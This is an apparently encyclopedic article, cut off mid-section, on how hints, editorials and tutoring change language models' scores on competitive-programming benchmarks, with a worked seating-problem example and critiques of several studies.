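# Hints and solution write-ups in testing language models on programming tasks

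## Programming contests, editorials and how models are scored

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve mathematical puzzles within a time limit, and an automatic judge checks whether each program works. The best-known contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school pupils compete individually, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university students compete in teams of three. Researchers also use contest problems to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the problems are difficult and their solutions are easy to check.

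In the ordinary test, a model receives only the problem statement, and the share of problems it solves is its unaided score. Some researchers also supply a hint, which can be any information about the solution beyond the problem statement. The fullest common hint is an editorial, a written explanation of how to solve the problem. The share of problems the model solves with a specified hint is its aided score. Comparing the two scores can help show whether a model fails because it doesn't find a method or because it finds one but writes a faulty program.

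### What a contest problem contains

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 problems from regional ICPC contests and a university course. They follow the usual layout. Each problem begins with a statement that describes the task in ordinary language, often through a story, followed by time and memory limits, exact input and output formats, and a few sample inputs with correct outputs.

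Contestants read a problem's limits as a clue to how fast the intended method must be. If a problem has 400,000 items and a time limit of one second, for example, comparing every item with every other is too slow, because it takes about 80 billion comparisons.

The sample tests are small and mainly clarify the problem statement. Programs are judged on hidden tests, which typically include very large inputs and tricky special cases. When a benchmark's hidden tests are incomplete, some wrong programs pass and scores come out too high. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in several earlier benchmarks. They built their own, *LiveOIBench*, from the official tests of informatics olympiads, with an average of 60 tests per problem.

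The judge compiles the program, runs it on the hidden tests and returns one verdict.

| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The program gave correct output on every test, within both limits |
| Compile error | The compiler could not turn the source text into a runnable program |
| Wrong answer | The program finished a test within the limits, but its output was incorrect |
| Time limit exceeded | The program was still running when its time ran out |
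| Memory limit exceeded | The program took more memory than the problem allows |
| Runtime error | The program crashed, for instance by reading past the end of an array |

Hadhoud and colleagues record only the first failure the judge finds, so a program with several faults still gets a single verdict. They count a refusal, or a solution in the wrong programming language, as a compile or runtime error. Because a verdict describes only the symptom, "wrong answer" can mean that the contestant chose a hopeless method or that they chose the right one and mistyped an index.

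Programming contests have different scoring rules. At the ICPC, a team gets credit for a problem only if one of its submissions passes every hidden test. At the IOI, each problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks with easier or harder constraints, so a slow but correct program earns partial credit.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Language models usually produce a different program each time they try, so researchers have to report how many tries they allowed along with the score. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by a single submission. Pass@k is the share solved by at least one of k submissions.

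Evaluators often estimate both from a larger batch. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k programs contains at least one correct program is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong programs) / (ways to choose k from all n)

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of three problems, and 10, 3 and 0 of them are correct. For the second problem, pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, because 21 of the 252 possible selections of five programs contain no correct one. Averaged over the three problems, the same model scores 43% on pass@1 and 64% on pass@5. The third problem scores 0 at any k, which leaves the most room for a hint to help.

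Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct program among the k. In a contest the judge does this, but contests penalise wrong submissions or limit the number allowed. A programmer at work may have no such judge, which is one reason to prefer pass@1.

### What an editorial is

An editorial describes the algorithm (the step-by-step method) for solving a problem and argues that it is correct and fast enough. Its author is usually the person who set the problem or someone who tested it before the contest. Hadhoud and colleagues call it a gold editorial when they use it as the standard of a correct solution.

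Organisers publish the editorial only after the contest ends, because it explains the solutions. The Singapore Informatics League held its first contest on 29 November 2025, and its *Task Editorial* (2025) is dated December. After an online round of the Swiss olympiad closed on 30 November 2025, the organisers released the results first and promised to publish the solutions later, according to Arn's *Second Round 2026 results*.

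Most editorials explain the solution in words and formulas and leave out the full program, although some organisers attach one. Contestants use several programming languages, and an explanation in words serves them all. The practice also reflects the view, expressed by Hadhoud and colleagues, that the plan is the contestant's main product and the code is a later translation of it. Experienced contestants can usually write the code themselves, so editorials tend to assume familiarity with standard techniques and skip routine steps.

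### A worked example: "Arts and Computing Students"

One of the 83 problems comes from a 2025 midterm contest at the National University of Singapore. In the problem, a table has 2N seats in a row, grouped into N pairs of neighbouring seats. Each seat holds a computing student (C), an arts student (A) or nobody (a dot). A student can move only into an empty seat directly beside them, which may belong to another pair. The program must decide whether some series of moves leads to an arrangement where every computing student shares a pair with an arts student. If so, it prints YES and a valid final arrangement. Otherwise, it prints NO. N can be as large as 200,000, and the time limit is one second.

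Students never jump over each other, so their order along the table never changes. The gold editorial assumes this. The task is then to split the line of students into groups of one or two, each taking one pair of seats, using as few pairs as possible. Two students may share a pair unless both are from computing, and only an arts student may sit alone.

The editorial solves this by dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Let dp[i] be the smallest number of pairs that can seat the first i students correctly. Then dp[i] is the smaller of two values:

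- dp[i−2] + 1, if students i−1 and i can share a pair
- dp[i−1] + 1, if student i can sit alone

A solution exists if the value for the last student is at most N. In the first sample, N = 3 and the seating is C.AAAC, so the students in order, without the empty seat, are C, A, A, A, C. The value dp[0] starts at 0, and ∞ marks an impossible seating.

| i | Student | Sharing with the previous student | Sitting alone | dp[i] |
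|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | no previous student | not permitted | ∞ |
| 2 | A | dp[0] + 1 = 1 | dp[1] + 1 = ∞ | 1 |
| 3 | A | dp[1] + 1 = ∞ | dp[2] + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | A | dp[2] + 1 = 2 | dp[3] + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| 5 | C | dp[3] + 1 = 3 | not permitted | 3 |

Five students need three pairs and the table has three, so the answer is YES. Tracing the choices backwards shows that students 4 and 5 share a pair, student 3 sits alone, and students 1 and 2 share a pair. This seating is written CAA.AC, which matches the sample output.

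The second sample shows why the order matters. N is 4, and the seating AAA.CCAC has four arts students and three computing students. If they could sit anywhere, three mixed pairs and one arts student alone would fit exactly. But the two neighbouring computing students cannot be paired with each other. The first must pair with the arts student before them and the second with the arts student after them, which leaves the last computing student without a partner. The correct answer is NO, but a program that only counted the students of each type would print YES.

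The idea is the fixed order, the aim of using few pairs, and the recurrence with its two cases. The rest is coding, in which the programmer has to remove the dots, set dp[0], choose a large number to represent ∞, record which case was chosen at each step, trace the choices back, and fill the unused seats with dots so that the printed line has exactly 2N characters. The editorial covers the tracing in half a sentence and omits most of the other steps.

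A mistake in any of those steps can make a program fail even if its idea is correct. An array with room for N students instead of 2N may crash the program, giving a runtime error. A program that recomputes earlier values instead of storing them exceeds the time limit. A program that leaves out the unused seats gets a wrong answer, the same verdict as a program that counts heads, which is the wrong idea. A model given the editorial doesn't have to find the idea but still has to write the code, and Hadhoud and colleagues designed their experiment around that separation.

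The editorial also offers a second, greedy solution, which fixes each choice as it goes and never revises it. The editorial's author adds that many teams rushed to code a greedy solution that was wrong, and recommends dynamic programming as the safe choice when in doubt, if it is fast enough. So human contestants, too, often got the algorithm wrong before they started coding.

### Unaided performance in late 2026

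Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can inflate the model's unaided score. The model may pass by recalling a solution, so evaluators prefer problems from contests held after the training data was gathered.

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show a capability it already has. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on the IOI 2025 problems from 304 to 502 out of 600 without retraining it. They let the model write many programs and revise them after seeing its scores. People disagree about whether giving a model a hint is an equally fair way to elicit a capability.

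An OpenAI system beat every human finalist in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest held in Japan in July 2026. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, the maximum under the point values on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access. Two hours in, several of its attempts at two problems had failed, and it solved the first of them only after about three hours. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the five problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists in the seven hours available.

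A month later Ficek and colleagues ran an NVIDIA system on the IOI 2026 problems while the olympiad was in progress and before the problems were public, which rules out contamination. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold medal threshold of 361.12 and the top score of 498.27 among nearly 400 human contestants. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives the top human score as 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

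Neither result is a pass@1 score. Both contests judge submissions during the contest, and the NVIDIA system could make 50 submissions per problem, the same number as a human contestant. To produce those submissions, it wrote up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem, on as many as 760 high-end processors. It had no editorial, so the result is unaided in the sense used here, but it measures the model together with extensive search.

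Models do less well when limited to a single submission. Ficek and colleagues also compared ten models, most of them already publicly downloadable, on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals. The best was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, with a pass@1 of 69.6%, meaning that a single attempt at these hard problems failed about three times in ten. At the time of the contest, an OpenAI system had solved all 12, according to The Decoder. Google's had solved 10, which would have ranked second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

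Easier tests no longer separate the leading models. One example is LiveCodeBench, a widely used collection of over 1,000 contest problems from 2023 to 2025. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running it on new models because scores have levelled off near the top (*LiveCodeBench*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and more than 70 entries scored above 80%. The problems are also old enough that they could be in recent models' training data, so the top scores may partly reflect recall.

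Many of the experiments with editorials tested an earlier generation of models, so their unaided scores greatly understate what the best systems can now do without help. In 2025 Zou and colleagues found that GPT-5, the strongest of their 34 models, fell short of the best humans in olympiad contests. It outscored about 82% of human contestants on average across 72 contests, even when they counted the best of its eight attempts at each problem. GPT-5 was also the strongest of the 19 models that Hadhoud and colleagues tested, which went back to GPT-4o from 2024. On the final LiveCodeBench table, GPT-5 ranks 28th with 85.91%, and a later version of GPT-4o scores 43.44%.

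## Kinds of hint and how much each one helps

Hints differ mainly in how much of the solution they give away. A hint can be as short as the name of an algorithm or as long as a working program. The table shows seven kinds of hint for the seating problem from the previous section, ordered roughly by how much they give away.

| Kind of hint | Example for the seating problem | What the model still has to do |
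|---|---|---|
| Algorithm name | Use dynamic programming | Notice the fixed order, find the recurrence, write the program |
| Time complexity | The running time should grow in proportion to N | Choose a method, then all of the above |
| One-sentence idea | The students' order never changes, so split the line into groups of one or two and use as few pairs of seats as possible | Find the recurrence, write the program |
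| Step-by-step description | Remove the dots, compute each dp[i] from the two values before it, record each choice, trace the choices back, fill in the dots | Write the program |
| Solved similar problem | A problem about cutting a row of items into the fewest valid pieces, with its solution and code | See the resemblance and adapt the method |
| Live tutoring | After a failed attempt: your program ignores where the students sit | Depends on the tutor |
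| Reference code | An accepted program | Copy or translate it |

Hints that give an algorithm's name or a time complexity reveal little. A name like "dynamic programming" covers a huge range of solutions, and the problem's limits already suggest how fast a solution must be.

Solved similar problems and live tutoring have no fixed place in the order, because a similar problem may share one technique with the task or be nearly identical to it, and a tutor may say only that a program is wrong or may dictate the answer. A full gold editorial, the kind of help Hadhoud and colleagues tested, usually reveals slightly less than a step-by-step description.

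Some graded hints follow a different order. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) prompts a language model to write three or four hints for a hard coding problem. The hints start with a general intuition, then suggest an algorithm or data structure, and then add implementation details, but they never include the code.

### Hints written from accepted solutions

The most detailed comparison of short and long hints is in *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs* (Li, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. The paper used the 165 test problems from the CodeContests collection. These problems come from the contest website Codeforces and all appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended.

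For each problem, Li and colleagues gave a language model the problem statement and an accepted program written by a human, and the model wrote an explanation in seven parts. They then gave GPT-3.5 the statement with just one of those parts as a hint, and it wrote a program in Python. They also checked that the hints contained no code.

One example is a problem called "Sign Swap", which gives the program a list of positive and negative numbers. A move swaps the signs of one positive and one negative number, and the program must decide whether some series of moves sorts the list. Because moves can put the minus signs anywhere, the program only needs to put them all at the front and check whether the list is in order.

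GPT-3.5's explanation of an accepted program shows how much the parts differ. Under "used algorithm" it wrote "a simple implementation of the problem statement", which is no help. The one-sentence version correctly describes counting the negative numbers, putting that many at the front and checking the order. The step-by-step version follows the program almost line by line and even includes the variable that stores the count.

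The table shows the share of problems solved with each hint, both when the model gets one attempt and when at least one of ten programs must be correct (pass@10, which Li and colleagues call solve@10).

| Hint given to GPT-3.5 | One program | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Algorithm name | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Time complexity | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| One sentence | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Short explanation | 6.1% | 23.6% |
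| Step-by-step description | 13.3% | 42.4% |

The algorithm's name made no difference even when the stronger GPT-4 supplied it, so empty hints like the one for "Sign Swap" can't be the whole reason. A better prompt helped more. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to summarise the problem, choose an algorithm and justify it before coding, it solved 9.1% of the problems in ten tries with no outside information.

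The best-of-ten scores exaggerate the effect of a single hint. For the unaided score, GPT-3.5 wrote ten programs from the same prompt, at a setting that makes its answers similar. For the aided scores, Li and colleagues wrote a hint from each of up to ten different accepted programs per problem, and GPT-3.5 wrote one program per hint. The aided runs therefore had varied hints as well as more information.

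Li and colleagues separated the effect of a one-sentence hint from the effect of having ten different ones. With ten explanations of the same accepted program, 12.1% of the 165 problems were solved. With ten programs written from a single explanation, the rate was 6.7%, or 11 problems compared with 10 without hints, so most of the gain disappeared. A single explanation by GPT-4 gave 10.9%, so the quality of the explanation matters too.

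They didn't repeat this check for step-by-step descriptions, so the 42.4% might also shrink under it. The scores for one program per problem avoid this difficulty, since each problem then has one hint and one attempt. On that measure, GPT-3.5 solved about 3 problems unaided, 7 with a one-sentence hint and 22 with a step-by-step description. The step-by-step description clearly helped, but it left more than 85% of the problems unsolved.

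The hints also changed how programs failed. Of the unaided programs that passed the sample tests, 49% ran out of time on the hidden tests, typically because they used brute force. With a one-sentence hint, 14% ran out of time, but wrong answers rose from 16% to 28%. A single sentence can describe a fast method but has little room for special cases. With a step-by-step description, only 11% ran out of time and 11% gave wrong answers.

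On the easiest problems, a one-sentence hint raised the share solved in ten tries from about 30% to about 70%, but no hint helped on the hardest. Nearly half of the 165 problems have a Codeforces rating above 2,000, which only about 7% of the site's participants reach, so the averages include many problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve with or without a hint.

All of these hints came from programs that had already passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with unaided attempts not completely fair. Because their step-by-step descriptions are based on these programs, they also reveal coding decisions that a typical editorial omits.

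### Solved similar problems

Human contestants often solve a new problem by remembering an old one. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave models a similar advantage. They collected 307 problems from the four levels (bronze, silver, gold and platinum) of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a contest for school pupils.

In the main method, the model first drafted a solution. A keyword search then compared the draft and the problem statement with the other 306 problems. The model received the best matches in its prompt, with explanations and code, and wrote its final solution. GPT-4 received two solved problems and GPT-3.5 received one. In a variant, the search picked a chapter from a programming textbook instead.

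Shi and colleagues also tried self-reflection, in which the model is given its program's results on the sample tests, writes an explanation of what went wrong and revises the program, up to three times. The model uses only public information and its own work, so self-reflection isn't a hint. The table gives pass@1.

| Help | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Textbook chapter | 2.0% | 10.3% |
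| Self-reflection | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Solved similar problems | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Similar problems and self-reflection | 8.8% | 20.2% |
| All three | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Similar problems alone raised GPT-4's score from 8.7% to 14.3%. The 20.2% score also reflects the chance to revise. Adding the textbook chapter to the other two kinds of help lowered the score, and four similar problems helped less than two. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made poor use of very long prompts. They chose the number of similar problems by trying several values on the same 307 problems, which slightly inflates the result.

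A similar problem can reveal a lot. On one silver problem, GPT-4's unaided program used a suitable method, Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, but had many small bugs. The search found another problem that needed the same algorithm, and GPT-4 borrowed the structure of that problem's code. GPT-4 already had the method, so the hint helped with the coding.

USACO also reuses its stories, sometimes setting an easier and a harder version of the same task. For about a third of the problems that GPT-4 newly solved, the prompt included at least one such related problem. Shi and colleagues argue that the paired versions need very different algorithms. They also found that performance dropped drastically when the prompt included only the statements of similar problems, without their solutions, which suggests that GPT-4 was using the solutions.

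Even when it was shown similar problems and used self-reflection, GPT-4 solved 36% of the bronze problems, 14% of the silver, 6% of the gold and none of the platinum.

### Live tutoring

Shi and colleagues then took 15 problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any of these methods. Thirteen were bronze, one was silver and one was gold. A human tutor who had the solutions discussed each problem with the model and commented on its programs. Each problem could have up to three sessions. In each session, the model could write up to five programs, and the tutor could run only one of them.

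GPT-4 went from 0 to 13 problems solved. GPT-3.5 stayed at 0, repeatedly making changes that had nothing to do with the tutor's comments.

Written rules allowed the tutors to mention general concepts or data structures that might be useful, work through a sample input, and say briefly where the code went wrong. Tutors could not give the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines, or explain the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it. Shi and colleagues read the conversations to check that tutors followed the rules, but some of the hints they describe seem to break the rules.

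| Problem | What the tutor conveyed | Within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry Cow | Don't use a heap, a structure that keeps the smallest or largest item within reach | Yes |
| The Lost Cow | Don't use dynamic programming | Yes |
| Photoshoot | Could the program use the order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly? | Doubtful |
| The Lost Cow | Calculate each new position from the starting position, not the current one | No |

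Telling the model to drop a method doesn't reveal the right one, so the advice against heaps and dynamic programming is allowed. It still helps because a tutor who has read the solution can be certain that a method won't work.

The "Photoshoot" hint is phrased as a question, but it contains the main idea. GPT-4 had been simulating the process step by step, and the hint pointed it to a direct calculation and to what that calculation should be based on. GPT-4 still had to work out the details, which involved counting odd and even positions.

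The second hint for "The Lost Cow" breaks the rule that tutors couldn't explain misunderstandings of the problem. In this problem, a farmer starts at position x on a straight road and walks to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4, and so on until he finds his cow. GPT-4 tended to add each step to the farmer's current position rather than to x, which takes him to x + 1, x − 1 and x + 3. Shi and colleagues list this mistake elsewhere in the paper as one of problem understanding.

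These examples don't show how many of the 13 successes depended on such hints, but they make the result weak evidence that a few minimal hints were enough. The 13 out of 15 also isn't comparable with a pass@1 score, because a tutor could reject several faulty programs by reading them before running one. The model therefore got something close to a judge's verdict on programs that were never run. The sample was also small and mostly from the easiest level. The contrast between the two models is more convincing, because both had tutors working under the same rules.

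### Help at each stage of the work

Tutoring mixes several kinds of help, which Yang, Liu and colleagues separated by stage in *ELABORATION* (2025): understanding the problem, planning a solution, writing the code or debugging it. They collected 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder and tested 12 models with feedback.

In the main experiment, another language model, OpenAI's o1-mini, stood in for the human helper. It gave feedback either as a "student", using its own knowledge, or as a "teacher", which also had notes on each problem, several accepted solutions, and pseudocode for the necessary algorithms (program outlines not written in a real programming language).

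On problems newer than the models' training data, the average pass@1 rose from 23.3% to 26.4% with the student's help and to 32.6% with the teacher's, so most of the benefit came from the notes and solutions. But much of the information was lost in conversation. GPT-4o rose from 38.7% to 48.8% with the teacher's help, while o1-mini scored 59.3% alone and without the notes.

Feedback helped most at the coding stage and least at the understanding stage, where the models already summarised the requirements correctly at least 90% of the time. They were much worse at planning, choosing a suitable algorithm for only 41% of the hard problems, but surprisingly, planning feedback helped less than coding feedback.

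The benefit of coding-stage feedback may come from how much of the solution it discloses. Yang and colleagues give an example for the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The teacher's message describes the whole solution step by step, including the plan. It explains how to store the board, place the queens row by row, check for conflicts and return the answer. Coding feedback was also the longest, and Yang and colleagues suggest that planning feedback may give more benefit for its length.

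Five graduate students in computer science helped GPT-4 Turbo debug its programs for 300 new problems. They could point out errors but not edit the code. Automatic debugging, with error messages and comments from o1-mini, had raised the share of problems solved from 33% to 38%. The students' help raised it to 62%, and raised the share of hard problems solved from 8% to 29%.

About 81% of the errors the students reported were real, compared with 23% for the automatic process. Yang and colleagues label these scores pass@1, but each exchange continued until the program was correct or ten rounds had passed, so the 62% measures a person and a model working together over several attempts.

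Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) combined debugging advice with fuller hints in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 80 problems from 2024 regional university contests, leaving out the hardest. The model solved 5 of the 80 without help.

Wei and colleagues diagnosed each failure and then gave the model targeted instructions, such as telling it to add a missing case or use a larger number type. This raised the number of solved problems to about 30. For the problems still unsolved, they started again with a prompt that explained how to model the problem, the idea of the algorithm and the implementation details, which brought the final total to 46. The number of bronze-level problems solved rose from 0 to 27 out of 36, and the number of silver-level problems solved rose from 1 to 8 out of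 31.

The first round of repairs suggests that many of DeepSeek-R1's failed programs were nearly correct. But Wei and colleagues had no comparison group in which the model retried the same number of times without advice, so some of the 46 may be due more to the extra attempts than to the advice.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer experiments have found much smaller effects, partly because they test different kinds of help. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked models to implement 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages, a total of 599 tasks. The prompt always named the algorithm, so even the baseline included the first of the seven kinds of hint in the table. The researchers then added either up to 20 lines of pseudocode or up to 80 lines of working code from another source.

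Adding pseudocode or code to the prompt did not help on average. Across 13 downloadable models, the score was 41.2% at baseline, 40.6% with pseudocode and 40.9% with code. The effect of the code may be somewhat diluted, because according to the appendix, the search found code for only 431 of the 599 tasks and the others used the ordinary prompt, though the main text says that every task received code.

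On the 219 tasks that models most often failed, scores rose from 12.9% to 15.8% with pseudocode and 16.9% with code. Given the overall averages, scores on the remaining tasks must have fallen by between two and three points. Maveli and colleagues conclude that hints help a model where its knowledge is limited and distract it where its knowledge is good. But chance could explain part of this pattern, because they selected the hard tasks by their low baseline scores, and scores on tasks chosen this way tend to rise on any second test.

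The two strongest models improved with both pseudocode and code. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, went from 69.6% to 73.6% with pseudocode and 74.6% with code, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B went from 88.0% to 89.0% and 90.2%. The pseudocode came from GPT-4o-mini, which scored 66.3% on the same tasks, so both models benefited from a weaker model's hints. Several of the weakest models did worse when given help.

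Maveli and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A step-by-step description helped GPT-3.5 with new problems, for which it usually lacked a method. A model asked for a famous algorithm by name may already have the method but fail on a detail of the programming language or the input format, and general pseudocode doesn't address such details.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, let models decide for themselves whether to take a hint. Each model played through 12-problem USACO contests with a budget of 20 million credits, which it spent mainly on generating text. It could also buy five kinds of hint for 500 to 1,500 credits each:

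- general contest strategy
- a textbook passage chosen to suit the problem
- a textbook passage on a topic the model names
- a solved similar problem
- a solved example on a chosen topic and level

The two best models rarely bought hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent an average of 2,500 credits per contest on them, enough for two to five, and GPT-5-Codex spent 1,100. The much weaker Qwen3-235B spent about 560,000, enough for at least 370 hints, but averaged only 1.6 points out of 54.

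The leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not score higher when hints were free. It averaged 12.0 points, compared with 13.2 in the standard setting, a small difference given that the free-hint average comes from three runs. GPT-5-Codex fell from 12.0 to 3.7 with free hints, but it scored between 3.7 and 5.7 whichever price or budget Zhou and colleagues changed, so free hints probably didn't cause the drop.

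Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models can't tell when they are stuck and need help. This is plausible because the models often submitted dozens of wrong programs for the same problem. But the hints may not have been worth reading. None of them contains information about the solution to the specific problem, and strong models have probably learned most of the textbook material already. An experiment would have to give every model the same hints, whether or not it asked for them, to separate the two explanations.

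## What an expert-written editorial adds, and what still fails

In an experiment published in January 2026, Hadhoud and colleagues had every model attempt every problem both with and without the full gold editorial, so the results don't depend on a model's ability to detect when it needs help. The change in score shows how much an expert's explanation adds. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the failures that remain with the editorial to coding, but some probably have other causes.

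### The design

The 83 problems come from seven contests in which human teams had already competed.

| Contest | Years | Problems | Teams in each contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm contests of a programming course, National University of Singapore | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 34 | 15 to 25 |
| ICPC Jakarta regional | 2017, 2018, 2019 | 36 | 75 to 80 |
| ICPC Asia Pacific Championship | 2024 | 13 | 65 |

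None of these contests is on large public contest sites such as Codeforces, and the university had kept its editorials private. This lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, because the 49 ICPC problems came from public repositories.

Every program was run on the official tests. In their notes on the dataset, Hadhoud and colleagues say the hidden tests for the university's problems are not public, so programs for those problems are submitted to Kattis, the judging site that holds the tests.

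Eight of the 19 models were closed systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 11 were downloadable. Each model wrote one program per problem in C++, the usual contest language, under each of three conditions:

- **Statement only.** The model received the problem statement with its time and memory limits.
- **Own editorial.** The model first wrote an editorial and then a program based on it.
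- **Gold editorial.** The model received the statement and the expert's editorial.

In both editorial conditions, the editorial appeared below the problem statement under the heading "Editorial guidelines (follow these exactly)". The prompt also included a general instruction to write code that "strictly follows the editorial instructions". The models could not run their programs or revise them after a failure.

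To compare levels of difficulty, Hadhoud and colleagues ranked the problems within each contest by the share of human teams that solved them, then divided the problems into an easiest third (26 problems), a middle third (28) and a hardest third (29). Because the ranking is separate for each contest, an "easy" championship problem may be harder than a "hard" one from a university midterm.

### How much the gold editorial helped

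With the gold editorial, average pass@1 rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. The 19 models together produced 595 accepted programs, up from 366, out of 1,577 in each condition. Every model's overall score improved, by 3.6 to 31.3 percentage points. The table shows pass@1 without help and with the gold editorial for the average and four of the models.

| Model | All problems | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
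|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% → 37.7% | 41.3% → 59.9% | 22.2% → 39.1% | 8.0% → 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 83.1% | 92.3% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 92.9% | 37.9% → 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% → 72.3% | 69.2% → 92.3% | 42.9% → 78.6% | 20.7% → 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% → 48.2% | 34.6% → 73.1% | 17.9% → 57.1% | 0.0% → 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% → 13.3% | 19.2% → 38.5% | 0.0% → 3.6% | 3.4% → 0.0% |

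GPT-5 went from solving 56 problems to solving 69. It gained one problem in the easiest third, five in the middle third and seven in the hardest. Of the 14 problems it still failed, 11 were in the hardest third.

The average gain was smallest on the hardest third, but the pattern differed between strong and weak models. GPT-5 had little left to gain on easy problems, so most of its improvement came from harder ones. GPT-4o doubled its score on the easiest third, from 5 problems to 10, but solved only one of the other 57 problems in either condition. An editorial helps most when a model lacks the idea for a problem but can write the code, and for a stronger model those problems tend to be harder.

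An editorial sometimes helped even weak models solve hard problems. Seven of the 19 models solved none of the hardest third of problems without help, and five of those seven solved at least one with the gold editorial.

Hadhoud and colleagues also placed each model on the original scoreboards as if it were an extra team, ignoring time penalties. Gold editorials raised some models by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 (last place) to 1 (first place). Only a handful averaged above 0.7 even with these editorials, which the human teams did not have.

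### How the verdicts changed

Wrong answers were the most common failure for nearly every model. With gold editorials, most models failed less often and gave fewer wrong answers, as one would expect if many of the programs written without editorials had followed a bad plan.

Compile errors were more persistent and remained frequent for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prose editorial does little to help a model that writes invalid C++ or stops halfway through a program.

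The Claude models exceeded the time limit unusually often across the three conditions. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that these models often had a plausible method but missed the optimisation it needed. A gold editorial normally supplies that optimisation, so a model that times out with the editorial may have ignored part of the text or coded the right method inefficiently, and both failures produce the same verdict.

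### The argument that only coding is left

Even with gold editorials, 982 of the 1,577 programs failed. Hadhoud and colleagues draw a direct conclusion about them: "Any remaining errors therefore arise from implementation limitations." By implementation they mean turning a plan into correct and efficient code. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The gold editorial describes a correct algorithm that is fast enough.
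- The editorial contains everything about the solution except the coding.
- The model understands the editorial and uses its algorithm.
- Each failed run contains a real attempt at a program.

If all four assumptions hold, a model that fails with the editorial must have failed at coding. The safest assumption is that the editorials are correct, because people who had set or tested the problems wrote them.

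Some failures come from coding. In one case, the expert who examined the models' own editorials judged DeepSeek-R1's method correct, but its program converted numbers into text at every check and ran out of time. This example doesn't show how many of the 982 failures are of the same kind.

### Whether the editorial contains the whole idea

All 19 models wrote longer editorials than the experts, who write for experienced contestants. The details an expert leaves out matter to a programmer in some cases but not others, as four problems from the 2025 university contest show.

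In "Dependency Flood", a university adds prerequisites between courses one at a time. The program must reject any prerequisite that would make it impossible to finish all the courses within K semesters. The gold editorial treats courses as points and prerequisites as arrows between them. For a new arrow from u to v, it gives the rule

f(u) + b(v) + 1 < K

where f(u) is the length of the longest chain of arrows ending at u, and b(v) is the length of the longest chain starting at v. The program should accept the new prerequisite exactly when the inequality holds. The editorial's whole proof of this rule is "Exercise."

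The explanation lacks a proof, but a programmer can apply the rule without one. The editorial also includes pseudocode for updating f after each new arrow. A model that still fails with this editorial has almost everything it needs, so its failure is good evidence of trouble with coding or a misreading.

The editorial for "Jaunt Through the Garden" explains a method whose running time grows with the square of N and leaves a faster one to the reader. That omission matters only if the slower method exceeds the time limit, which it probably doesn't, since the editorial presents it as a solution.

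The omission in "Hungry Piplups" is more serious. Each day one penguin swims to a chosen iceberg in a long row and, if that one is taken, moves to the next free one. The program must answer questions about which icebergs would be free if only the penguins from a given range of days had come. There can be a million days, so replaying them for every question is too slow.

The gold editorial uses a segment tree, a structure that stores results for blocks of days and combines a few blocks to cover any range. The difficult part is combining two blocks. Suppose the earlier block's penguins occupy icebergs 2 and 3, and the later block's penguins alone would occupy 3 and 4. Together they occupy 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the later penguins have to move along.

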